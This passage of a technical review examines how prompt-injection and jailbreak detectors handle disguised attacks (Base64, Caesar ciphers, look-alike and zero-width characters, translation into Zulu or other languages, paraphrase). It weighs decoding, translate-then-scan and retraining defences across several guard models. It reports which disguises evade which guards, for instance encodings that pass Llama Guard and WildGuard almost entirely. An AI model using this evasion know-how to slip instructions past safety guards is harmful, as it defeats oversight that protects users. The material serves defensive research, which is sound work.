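| LlamaGuard with fine-tuning | 92.31% | 91.67% |
| LlamaGuard with both | 94.05% | 92.09% |

The results section's recall figure of 94.05% is probably more reliable than the 92.09% figure, because the paper also reports an overall score of 96.44% for the complete system. That score is √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)), so a recall of 92.09% would cap it at about 96.0%. If the score uses the results section's recall figures, it also implies false-alarm rates of about 0.1% for LlamaGuard with or without decoding, and about 1% with fine-tuning. Decoding would then have added almost no false alarms, as expected if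 it leaves plain English prompts unchanged.

On either set of numbers, decoding adds 18.6 points to LlamaGuard and less than 2 points to the fine-tuned version. The rates for the three encoded or translated methods help to explain why:

| Method | LlamaGuard | With decoding and fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

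Decoding can only help with these three methods, which make up three tenths of the test. A perfectly decoded prompt is identical to the plain request, and LlamaGuard catches 81.64% of plain requests. If decoding had brought all three methods up to that level, the average over ten methods would have risen by about 20.5 points. It rose by 18.6, so the decoding layer recovered roughly nine tenths of what it could. Decoding alone would have brought Base64 only to 81.64%, so fine-tuning must have supplied about 17 points of its 98.74%.

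Decoding could add little after fine-tuning. The rates above imply that the other seven methods averaged about 97% in the complete system. If decoding didn't affect those seven, the fine-tuned model must have caught 81% to 85% of the encoded and translated prompts without it, depending on which set of numbers is right. The original LlamaGuard caught 13%.

A guard is unlikely to have learned to decipher text from so little training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 5% of the attack prompts, 940 in all, or about 94 for each of the ten methods. The test prompts use the same ten methods, and because the split was random, the same harmful request can appear in training under one disguise and in testing under another. All 940 training examples had the label "unsafe", and the researchers disguised only harmful requests. A guard could therefore score very well by learning that Base64 means "unsafe".

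The small gain from decoding is a poor guide to its value because the test contains no harmless encoded texts. In real use, decoding's main advantage over a guard that has learned to recognize Base64 is that it makes it possible to tell harmless encoded text from harmful. Combining decoding with such a guard can lose this advantage. If the guard flags anything encoded, and the rule is to block when any version scores high, the original text triggers the block regardless of how the decoded version scores.

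Decoding adds little delay. Base64 decoding took 0.2 milliseconds and the Zulu step 0.5. The Caesar search took 37 because it calls the language detector for each shift. The whole layer added 11% to the 333 milliseconds that the fine-tuned guard takes.

### Unread content and unenforced rules

Whether a defender should decode or retrain depends on why the guard misses an encoded attack. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) distinguishes two causes. In a capability failure, the guard's internal computation never recovers the harmful content, so its verdict is based on the undecoded string. In a policy failure, the computation recovers the content, but the guard still answers "safe".

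Policy failures and capability failures need different remedies. A guard can be treated as two functions, where h turns a text into an internal vector and g turns that vector into a verdict. Training on verdicts mostly changes g. In a policy failure, the vectors for harmful and harmless texts differ, and a better g can use the difference. In a capability failure, the vectors for encoded harmful and harmless texts do not differ in any relevant way, so every possible g blocks both at about the same rate. Changing g can then move the guard from passing all encoded texts to blocking all of them, but it cannot make the guard separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Fine-tuning also changes h, and enough examples might in principle teach a guard to decode, but a short program can decode Base64 perfectly.

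Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, an open guard with 7 billion parameters, on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They disguised the prompts in 19 ways and included a line naming the encoding with each one. The table gives the number of harmful prompts blocked out of 100.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve encodings and ciphers, including Base64 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
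| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Zero-width characters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |

For comparison, the guards blocked 98 and 99 of the harmful prompts when the text was undisguised, but also 23 and 45 of the harmless ones, which resemble the harmful ones by design. Even so, block rates fall to almost nothing under encodings and ciphers, and adjusting the threshold is unlikely to fix that. WildGuard's block rate of zero for full-width letters is easy to fix with NFKC normalization.

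To identify the kind of failure, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a guard's internal vectors as input. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it unchanged to the disguised prompts. If it still separated them, the guard's vectors still contained information about the hidden content. They recorded the guard's verdict in the same run.

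Most of the probe's apparent successes disappeared once controls were added. By an ordinary significance test, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 disguises for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard. But the harmful prompts were longer on average (86 characters against 74), and a probe can pick up length alone. Comparing prompts of similar length reduced the counts to 6 and 7. The researchers then asked each guard's base model, the general model it was built from, to write out the decoded text. The base model failed every time on some disguises, and the probe's scores on those set a floor that a genuine result had to exceed. This left 4 disguises for each guard. Testing the probe only on prompts it had not encountered in plain form left 3 for Llama Guard 3 and 4 for WildGuard.

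A final check removed one more disguise from WildGuard's list, because the guard blocked harmless plain text accompanied by the line announcing the encoding more often than it blocked the disguised attacks. Three disguises remained for each guard. One was reversed word order, which leaves every word intact and served only as a comparison, so the findings concern the other two, look-alike letters and zero-width characters.

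The most striking result of the first analysis was among those that did not hold up. For one Caesar cipher, the probe had suggested that Llama Guard 3 represented the content of 77% of prompts, yet it blocked none. Llama Guard 3's base model could not decode that cipher, so the probe was almost certainly responding to something other than the content.

A modest policy failure remains. With zero-width characters, about 8 in 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3 and 7 in 100 for WildGuard passed the guard even though the probe could recover their content. For look-alike letters, the estimates were 3 and 4 in 100, with a range that includes zero. For ciphers, the researchers call the cause unmeasured because the content could be present in a form that a linear probe misses. The base models' failures make a capability failure the likelier explanation, but the study doesn't prove it. The study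 also doesn't show that either guard could have used the content the probe found. Testing that would require altering the internal vector and checking whether the verdict changes.

To test whether guards react to the look of an encoding, Zhang and colleagues searched for prompts that a guard blocked although the probe found no content. For the disguises that passed the controls, at most 1 in 100 prompts fit this pattern, so neither guard seems to flag text merely for being encoded. If DecipherGuard's fine-tuned guard does, it probably learned this from the 940 examples.

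### What the list of decoders leaves out

Few developers publish which encodings their scanners miss, but Louck and colleagues do. Their scanner for payment agents combines keyword patterns with a comparison against known harmless text, and they list what it catches without any dedicated decoder:

| Disguise | Caught? |
| --- | --- |
| Look-alike, zero-width and full-width characters | Yes |
| HTML character codes, HTML comments, code blocks | Yes |
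| Six languages other than English | Yes |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly |
| Base64 | No |
| URL encoding | No |
| Nested encodings, such as compressed data inside Base64 | Not tested |

For the last row, they propose the loop described above, which applies every decoder until nothing changes and rescans at each level, but they leave it as future engineering work. The table records whether the scanner caught each disguise but gives no rates, so we can't tell from it how often the scanner misses a disguise marked "yes".

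The same scanner flagged all 24 attacks in a comparison with simplified versions of other defences, and it blocked 23 of them outright. Those 24 cannot have depended on Base64 or URL encoding, or the scanner would have missed some. A perfect score on a static test can thus sit alongside two common encodings that get through every time. The scanner also wrongly blocked 6 of 50 harmless texts chosen for their variety, such as return policies and developer documentation, before anyone added a single decoder. (Louck and colleagues rely mainly on a different defence, which checks that the signed shopping cart matches the products the merchant displayed, and which rewording cannot affect.)

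The decoders on the list will always fail on some encoded text. In one malicious package, CASHEWS found a Base64 string but could not recover the code inside because the attacker had compressed it first. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the file a maliciousness score of 0.3. When CASHEWS shortened the unreadable string, the score rose to 0.9. This is only one case, but it suggests that a detector should give some weight to a long string it cannot decode. A defender might remove such strings before the text reaches the protected model, which would inconvenience a user with a legitimate encoded attachment less than blocking the message would.

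The decoders also have to match the protected model, because an encoding that the model cannot decode is unlikely to deliver an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that Zhang and colleagues used for Llama Guard 3, never decoded 12 of their 19 disguises, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they used for WildGuard failed on 14. Larger models can probably decode more. A developer can run the same test on the protected model by asking it to write out harmless sentences given in each encoding, and then build a decoder for every encoding it can decode. The developer would need to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

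## Does translating the input into English first help?

One step in DecipherGuard's decoding layer translated Zulu prompts into English. Translation lets an English detector score text in languages it never trained on, but unlike Base64 decoding, it isn't exact. Two good translators will write different English for the same German email, and either may lose something, so the invariance argument gives no guarantee for translation.

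Most of the measurements come from classifiers for toxic or harmful content. They suggest that translating helps when the alternative is a classifier without suitable training data, but less often when a well-matched classifier exists. None of the works cited here makes this comparison for injection detectors.

### The four steps

A translate-then-scan filter begins with a language identifier, a small classifier that predicts which language a text is in. English text goes straight to the detector. A translation model converts any other text to English, the detector scores both the original and the translation, and the filter blocks the text if either score exceeds the threshold.

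*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) filters harmful content by translating input from 132 languages into English and scoring the translation with a 3-billion-parameter classifier. The classifier sees only the translation, so it has no other text to use when the translation is bad.

Scoring both the original and its translation can wrongly block more harmless texts from people who don't write in English. If the detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts in each version, the rate stays at 1% for English writers but can reach 2% for everyone else, and an average over mostly English traffic would hide the difference. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), which covers classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a person, recommends setting thresholds for each language and never on pooled data. The same advice makes sense for a translating filter.

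### Training on many languages instead

A detector can also learn the languages directly. It then needs labelled examples but no translator at run time. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small guard against injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests, with about 40% of its training data in English. Its developers measured recall on English and Russian prompts from Aya Red-teaming, a collection of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers from models.

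| Guard | Parameters | Recall, English | Recall, Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 90.9% | 73.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 62.3% | 69.6% |

If the two sets of prompts are about equally hard, a perfect translator could recover most of the 17 points that WildGuard loses in Russian. The other four guards do no worse in Russian, so they have no loss to recover. The test results don't include false-positive rates, though, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro did worse than the other guards on SimpleSafetyTests, an English benchmark, where it caught 91.0% of the harmful prompts and each of the others caught 99.0%.

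Labelled attacks are scarce in most languages, so developers often make them by translating English ones. *CREST* (2025) describes a safety classifier meant to cover 100 languages and trained on data machine-translated into 13, chosen so that related languages would benefit.

Translation can make the labels in training data wrong. If the translator softens an attack into a harmless sentence, the sentence is still labeled "malicious", and the classifier learns to flag harmless text. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, filter out such errors. For each English prompt and each target language, a model writes three translations and translates each one back into English. The researchers score how well the back-translation matches the original and check that a translated jailbreak still works as one. They kept 3,471 prompts in 11 languages. Their detector reached an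 F1 score (which combines recall with the share of blocked texts that are attacks) of 98.5%, and 97.1% on languages it had not trained on. *CultureGuard* (2025) uses a simpler filter, keeping only examples whose original and back-translation get the same label from an English guard.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) translated plain harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, but left the attack framings in English because they depend on English wording. That is reasonable for a classifier of harmful content, but an injection detector has a harder task because it must recognize the framing itself, such as an order to override earlier instructions. *MIPIAD* (2026) addressed this task by generating indirect injections in English and Bangla with the help of the translation model NLLB-200, and tested its detector in both languages.

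A third design needs neither a translator nor new training. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that uses a multilingual model to convert a prompt in any language into a vector, then blocks the prompt if its vector is close enough to that of a known English jailbreak. Like any filter that compares prompts with known attacks, it depends on which attacks it has to compare against.

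### Translated against native scanning

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared translating text first with classifying it in the original language. It used ten datasets of toxic comments in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. Where the available classifiers had trained on a different kind of data, the best translation pipeline beat the best direct one in 13 of 16 languages. Where a classifier had trained on data like the test set, translation did better in only 3 of 7.

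The comparison used the best combination for each approach, and there were more combinations to choose from with translation because any translator can be paired with any English classifier. But with one classifier held fixed, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the larger choice probably explains little of the result.

Translating first helped more when the translation was better and when the language had more web text, so it helped least in the languages that most need help. By contrast, when a general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the judging, translating first helped most in low-resource languages (those with little text to train on). It beat not translating in six of seven of them, presumably because the model understands those languages poorly.

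Most of these results measure only how well a classifier ranks toxic text above harmless text. As the two versions of Prompt Guard showed, a good ranking is weak evidence of high recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

The X-Guard results show how much a weak translator can reduce accuracy. Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 English texts into 132 languages and ran the full pipeline. The classifier was right on 97.20% of the English texts and 70.38% of the others. They traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, their translator scored about 40 in the languages its base model already covered and 19 in the ones they added. In seven languages that Llama Guard officially supports, X-Guard beat the larger of two Llama Guard 3 models in some and lost to it in others, by 1 to 17 points.

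DecipherGuard's recall on Zulu prompts rose from 32.73% to 76.33%, which is the closest comparison of one guard with and without translation, but the gain includes the effect of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues don't report Zulu recall for translation alone, but their other figures allow a rough lower bound. The decoding layer's average gain of 18.6 points across ten attack methods is about 186 points in total, and perfect decoding of Base64 and the Caesar cipher could account for at most about 156 of them. If the layer didn't affect the other seven methods, at least about 30 points came from Zulu, so translation alone raised recall there to at least 63%, roughly double the untranslated rate. The corresponding false-alarm figures come from English prompts, so they don't cover harmless Zulu messages.

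*Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports much higher detection rates for a filter that translates prompts before checking them for injections and jailbreaks, above 96% for every combination of language and protected model. The paper calls the translation layer critical, but the 96% figure comes from a comparison with undefended models, which doesn't isolate the effect of translation. The results are also inconsistent, since the paper reports that 24,144 of 24,145 prompts were classified correctly but lists eight errors (one missed attack and seven false positives).

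### What a change of language costs an agent guard

Translating input into English can recover at most the performance a detector loses on other languages. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured that loss for 19 guards that judge each action an AI agent is about to take. They translated only the user's request (for most guards, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic) and kept the agent's history, the proposed action and the correct label the same. To measure noise, they also tested the guards after changing only a few spaces.

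The cost depended heavily on the guard:

- Two of the strongest commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no significant change in recall or false positives in any language tested.
- Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly kept their recall but tended to block more harmless actions. The largest increase was 5.0 points, for one model in Amharic.
- All the significant losses of recall were in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One lost 7.4 points in Amharic, from a starting recall of only 54%.

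Translating back to English would not help every guard. ShieldAgent, a guard built for this task, blocked 44% of harmless actions in English and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in each of the other languages, with little change in recall. Even a perfect translator would bring its rate of blocked harmless actions back up to 44%.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translate-then-scan as a possible fix for the guards that block too much, but did not test it. They also didn't translate the agent's history, which contained the injected text, so the study measures what happens to a Turkish-speaking user but leaves out injections in Turkish, the case that matters most here.

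The missing experiment would use injections and similar-looking benign prompts written by native speakers of, say, Spanish, Turkish and Swahili. It would test a multilingual injection detector, an English detector that reads translated input, and the two combined, with each threshold set to block the same share of harmless texts in each language. Comparing their recall would then show whether translation helps. Machine-translated test prompts would probably make translation look more effective than it is, since the translator would only have to reverse another program's work.

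### Where the translation step fails

A text can skip translation if the system misidentifies its language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* notes that identification is weaker for low-resource languages. Even a good identifier can label an email as English when one paragraph is in another language. A defender can identify the language of each sentence separately, as X-Guard does for prompts that mix languages. On 100 such prompts, half of them harmful, X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 62% correctly.

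The translation may also lose the harmful meaning. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 296 harmful requests that language models had translated from English. The translations fully preserved meaning and intent in 96.6% of cases for Haitian Creole, 91.2% for Swahili, 88.5% for Lao and 74.0% for Igbo. If a detector caught 90% of attacks in English but missed every attack whose translation failed this audit, it would catch about 67% in Igbo. This estimate is pessimistic because the audit counted partly preserved meaning as failure, and translating into English may be easier than translating out of it.

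Average translation quality is a poor guide to this risk. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied how often language models refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests were for models to refuse in one language than in English, but severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases.

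If the translator is a language model, an injection can act on it. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) tests whether translators follow an instruction in the source text instead of translating it. A translator that doesn't follow the instruction can still fail by leaving it out. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) separates translations that do this from those that render the injected instruction as ordinary text. Leaving it out removes the one sentence the detector needs to score, though for most users the omission would be harmless or even welcome. A model hardened against injection may therefore be a worse translator for this purpose.

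A translation model may also refuse the input, as Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did with toxic comments in the Meta study. A polite English refusal would look harmless to a detector, so a filter should treat refusals as failed translations. Fine-tuning Llama on translation data reduced refusals in every language and improved the ranking of toxic text in 11 of 17, though accuracy fell in some low-resource languages.

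Translation also takes time, which DecipherGuard's figures understate. It reports a median of 0.5 milliseconds for the Zulu step, but only about 8% of the test prompts were in Zulu, so that figure mostly measures the language check. A translated prompt has to wait for the translator and then for a second scan, although the original can be scanned during translation.

An operator who copied DecipherGuard's use of Google's translation service would send the private messages of customers who write in Zulu, and only theirs, to an outside company. Running a translator on the operator's own servers, such as NLLB-200 or the one in X-Guard, avoids the disclosure. In the Meta study, however, NLLB's results depended more on how well-resourced the language was than the language-model translators' results did.

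### Paraphrasing and round-trip translation

Translation converts a text into a language the detector can handle. Paraphrasing is a different operation, although the same model could do both. It rewrites English text in English, in the hope of removing whatever made the detector misclassify it. Round-trip translation does the same by translating the text into another language and back.

The idea goes back to baseline-defence studies of 2023, when a major concern was attack strings found by automated search. Such strings often look like gibberish and tend to stop working when reworded. But a faithful paraphrase of an injection written in ordinary words is still an injection, and the detector still has to recognize it.

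Rewriting could help with misspelled or garbled text, which no fixed table repairs completely. But it doesn't guarantee consistent output, because two disguised copies of one sentence may be paraphrased differently. The rewriting model can also soften the text, refuse to rewrite it, or follow its instructions, as a translator can.

The X-Guard test in effect measures round-trip translation, since its English texts were translated into 132 languages and back. Accuracy fell by 27 points. A round trip through German with a strong translator would surely reduce accuracy less, but Jiang and colleagues and CultureGuard both use filters because translation changes the meaning of some texts, or even their safety label.

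Demirkiran and Ernstberger's controls offer a little evidence on rewording alone. They rewrote the user's requests in English in six ways, and no general-purpose guard changed its verdicts by more than 1.4 points beyond its own noise. But they left the attacks unchanged, so the result doesn't show how paraphrasing an injection would affect a detector's score. None of the later works cited here puts a paraphraser in front of an injection detector and measures recall and false positives.

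## How much does retraining on disguised examples add?

Retraining on disguised copies of existing examples changes the detector, whereas cleaning, decoding and translation change only the text it reads. The retrained detector can learn to treat "cаlendar" with a Cyrillic а the same as "calendar".

The simplest version, data augmentation with fixed transforms, needs only a list of small programs that alter text. The developer picks them beforehand, without checking which ones fool the current detector. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* used eight, including transliteration, random capitals, inserted symbols and swapped keyboard layouts. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes another safety classifier, lists character noise, typos, digits in place of letters, paraphrased words and reordered syntax.

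### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let θ be the detector's parameters, f(x; θ) its score for a text x, and ℓ a loss that grows as the score moves away from the correct label y. Let T be the set of transforms, including the one that leaves the text alone. A defender who expects attackers to choose the most effective disguise would want to

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max{ ℓ(f(t(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ) : t in T }.

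For each of the n training texts, the inner maximum selects the version on which the detector's loss is highest. Training then lowers the loss on that version.

Random augmentation draws a transform t with a fixed probability p(t), so it will instead

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ p(t) ℓ(f(t(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ).

Random augmentation minimizes the average loss over transforms instead of the maximum, and that average can look good while the detector still fails on one transform. Suppose a detector gives the right label 95% probability on seven versions of an attack and 5% on the eighth. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss is about 0.05 on each of the seven and 3 on the eighth. The average is 0.42, which looks tolerable, but an attacker who finds the eighth version will get through. Worst-case training would use the whole update on that version, while random augmentation with equal probabilities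 draws it one time in eight.

The same gap appears in measured results. Averaged over eight test transforms, HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly blocked 13.9% of harmless Russian requests. For requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, the rate was 26.2%, even though that transform was in its training set. (A Russian speaker who forgets to switch from the English layout types "ghbdtn" when they mean "привет", or "hello".)

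If the detector can reach zero loss on every version of a text, the average and worst-case objectives agree, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are. They differ when the detector can lower its loss on one disguise only by raising it on another, or when T is so large that random draws rarely include the worst case. Trying eight transforms takes eight passes per training text, and trying every combination of them takes 256. Replacing any subset of the letters in a 40-letter sentence with look-alikes gives over a trillion versions, so the developer has to use a generator that searches for versions the detector misses.

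Random sampling also makes combinations of changes rare in the training data. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which studies how typos affect probes, applies each of four kinds of small typing change to a training text with probability one half, so only about one text in sixteen contains all four.

### Benign texts need the same disguises

Suppose a share π of the training texts is malicious, and the developer disguises a share q₁ of the malicious texts and q₀ of the benign ones. Among the disguised texts, the malicious share is then

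πq₁ / (πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀).

If the developer disguises only attacks, q₀ is zero and every disguised training text is malicious. The classifier can then get all of them right by flagging anything that looks odd, without using the words. DecipherGuard's training set disguised only attacks. If q₀ equals q₁, the malicious share of disguised texts is π, the same as among undisguised texts, so the disguise doesn't help predict the label. If q₀ is above zero but below q₁, the classifier gets a partial shortcut. For example, if half the training texts are malicious (π), and 40% of malicious texts (q₁) and 10% of benign texts (q₀) are disguised, four out of five disguised texts are malicious.

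HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers disguised both harmful and harmless training examples so that disguise would not reveal the label. Where they could, they also paired each harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject, such as drugs with pharmacology, so that the topic would not reveal it either. The guard still blocked disguised harmless requests far more often than plain ones, of which it blocked only 1.6%.

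Test sets need disguised benign texts for the same reason. Shire and Kim's disguised set contains only attacks, so a detector that blocked every text with a zero-width character would get a perfect score on the attacks disguised that way.

### Keeping versions of one text together

Augmentation also makes it easy to accidentally invalidate a test. Suppose a dataset holds each source text in nine versions, one plain and eight disguised, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training and 20% to testing. The chance that all eight other versions of a given test row also land in the test set is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. Almost every test text therefore has another version in training, and the detector can score well by remembering the words that the disguise left unchanged.

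Shire and Kim avoid this by grouping each source text with all its paraphrases and disguised copies before splitting the data, then keeping each group on one side of the split. An easy extra check is to normalize every text with the cleaning step from earlier sections and look for identical strings on both sides.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian injections, but at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps its training corpus. Its developers searched for overlap within each language, so they could not match an English test prompt with its Russian translation in the training data. They warn that a low measured overlap on the English set doesn't prove the set is independent of the training data.

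*edge-guard*, one developer's model card for a small injection and jailbreak detector, suggests how large the inflation can be. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 99.5% of attacks under a random split. When the developer retrained it with whole source datasets held out, it caught 61.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 27 points. This test is harsher than keeping siblings together because the style of the attacks also changes, so the gap probably overstates the effect of leaked copies alone.

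### Recovery on disguises seen in training

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers compared it with other guards on harmful and harmless Russian requests, in both plain and disguised form. Its training set included five of the eight transforms used in the test.

| Guard | Parameters | Harmless blocked, plain | Harmless blocked, disguised | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
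| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 2% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 7% | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 3% | 5% | 12% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest disguised requests of the four guards, but also the fewest plain ones. Disguise raised its miss rate by 8 points, about as much as it did for the two Qwen guards. HiveTraceGuard-Pro also blocked the most disguised harmless requests. The guards differ in base model and in all their training data, so the table can't show how much of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's performance comes from the transforms. The comparison also favours it, because its developers wrote the test set and used it to make development decisions.

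The probe in *Latent Undertow* was trained on randomly altered text and caught 97.5% of its targets in clean text at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 93.8% when five typing changes were applied at once, so after retraining it still lost almost 4 points on changes closely related to those it had trained on.

These scores are from detectors after retraining. Measuring how much the disguised copies added requires two detectors that differ only in whether their training data included those copies, and commercial vendors rarely release such pairs.

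### Two releases of Protect AI's detector

Protect AI, a security company, publishes two versions of an open injection detector, both built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-base. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that the evasion rate for character changes fell from about 77% on the first version to 20% on the second, while the rate for word substitution fell only from about 95% to 68%.

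Protect AI's documentation doesn't mention any training on disguised text. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a new dataset limited to English injections, some of them written from research papers, security competitions and user feedback, and reports more than 20 trial configurations. For the first version, *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* lists a different collection of public datasets, with about 30% injections and 70% ordinary prompts. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, a user, timesler, asked for more detail about the second version's data, and the company replied that it had to balance transparency with confidentiality.

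The second version is also much better at recognizing undisguised attacks. On a somewhat larger set of attacks, the first version caught 38% in plain form and the second caught 84%, so the miss rate on plain attacks fell by 46 points, compared with 57 points on character-altered attacks. Most of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from better ordinary detection.

Protect AI's own test showed little sign of this. On 20,000 prompts from datasets left out of training, the first version had a recall of 99.6% and the second 99.74%.

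### Prompt Guard 2

Meta changed the training data, the tokenizer and the loss between the two versions of Prompt Guard. The new data include Meta's own synthetic injections and material from deliberate attempts to defeat earlier versions (red-teaming). The tokenizer change is meant to handle broken-up words.

The new loss has a different purpose. The network produces two raw numbers, b for "benign" and m for "malicious", and the score is eᵐ / (eᵇ + eᵐ). Ordinary training keeps rewarding a larger b on benign texts long after the verdict is right. With b = 3 and m = 0 the score is already 0.05, and with b = 10 it is 0.00005. Meta adds a penalty based on a quantity called energy,

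E = −ln(eᵇ + eᵐ),

which is about −3 in the first case and −10 in the second. The penalty applies to benign texts whose energy is strongly negative, so it discourages the network from becoming extremely sure of the particular harmless texts it trained on. The model card gives no formula for Meta's exact version.

According to Meta, the penalty improves precision on unfamiliar data. This can also raise recall at a 1% false-positive rate, because the highest-scoring benign texts set the threshold. If fewer unfamiliar benign texts score near 1, the threshold can be lower and the detector catches more attacks.

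Meta credits the loss with the large jump in recall on its private benchmark, but elsewhere on the same card it also credits the larger training set. It publishes no test that changes one thing at a time, and no figure for the tokenizer's effect. In AgentDojo, a test environment where injections try to divert an agent from its task, Meta reports that the first version prevented 67.6% of attacks and the second 81.2%, when both were set to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. That result also combines the changes to the loss, training set and tokenizer.

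Independent tests don't settle the question. Hackett and colleagues tested only the first version. Shire and Kim found low recall in the second, but they tested it only at its default threshold, so their results don't show how much a lower threshold would help. Meta lists adaptive attacks as a limitation and recommends fine-tuning on the application's own data.

### Raw or normalized training text

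The controlled comparison comes from *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text. The researchers trained one classifier on about 1.5 million human and machine texts and another on a normalized copy of the same texts. One-third of the texts came from RAID, a benchmark of articles in plain form and under attacks such as look-alike letters, zero-width spaces and paraphrasing. They ran each classifier on raw and on normalized test text, then submitted the scores to RAID's public leaderboard, which keeps the labels of its 672,000 test rows hidden.

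| Training text | Text at the scan | Recall, all rows | Recall, undisguised rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Two disguises, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces, cause nearly all the loss in the first row. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier trained on normalized text and tested on raw text caught 11.1% of machine-generated texts with look-alike letters and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text, with no normalization in training or testing, raised these rates to 85.8% and 73.8% at the same false-positive rate. These gains of over 70 points are the clearest measurement here of what disguised examples add when the detector is tested on the same disguises.

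Normalizing the training set turns an article with look-alike letters back into the plain article, which is already in the corpus, and the usual deduplication then deletes one of the two. In a sample of 1,892 RAID rows, 1,223 distinct texts remained. This undoes the augmentation, so the classifier is trained without any disguised texts. Normalizing at scan time instead converts a disguised text into the plain form the classifier was trained on. This doesn't harm a classifier trained on raw text, because its training set also included plain articles.

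When the classifier was trained on raw text and inputs were normalized at scan time, recall on both disguises was 96.98%, the same as for undisguised text, as expected from the invariance argument. Normalization also helped a detector with no trained classification layer, raising its ranking score on text disguised with zero-width spaces from 0.604 to 0.875, where 0.5 is chance.

Some comparisons in the table are more reliable than others. The two rows for training on normalized text use the same network, as do the two for training on raw text, so random variation in training can't explain the gains from normalizing text at the scan (15 points and 3 points). When the scan is normalized, the difference between raw and normalized training is only 2 points, and it comes from two separate training runs. When the researchers repeated one configuration with three random seeds, the results spanned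 10.7 points. A parallel set of classifiers with extra hand-made features favoured raw training by 7 points, which is weak support for it. The classifier trained on normalized text also had about 35% fewer RAID rows to learn from.

The stronger reason to keep the training text raw is that cleaning can fail. If an attacker uses a character missing from the normalization table, a detector trained only on normalized text falls back to the performance in the first row of results, whereas raw training text at least includes some altered letters.

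Adding more disguised examples soon stopped helping. Training on the full RAID split, about six times as much data, raised recall on RAID by 0.55 points but lowered it by 3.4 points on MAGE, a separate collection of machine-written text. Normalizing text at scan time reduced performance slightly, by 0.09 to 0.24 points on nine of the twelve RAID categories. The cleaning step also strips accents from letters, and all the data were in English, so a multilingual detector would need a gentler cleaning step.

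The results suggest training an injection detector on raw text with disguised copies of both classes, and cleaning text only when scanning it. Any disguise that cleaning fully undoes then has the same loss as the cleaned plain text, so it drops out of the maximum in the worst-case objective. The disguised copies help mostly with disguises that cleaning doesn't remove, such as typos and rewordings. Cleaning can also change plain text, for example by lowercasing it, so it would be sensible to add cleaned copies to the training set too. None of the works cited here tests that mixture on injections.

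Retraining is needed most against rewording, but Mady and colleagues report that adding machine-made paraphrases to the training set of an earlier version of their system lowered its average accuracy on three test collections from 92.3% to 91.4%. This result may not carry over to prompt injection. Their classifier has to tell human writing from machine writing, and a program's paraphrase of a human article is partly machine-written, so the added copies blur that distinction. Rewording an injection doesn't blur its label in this way.

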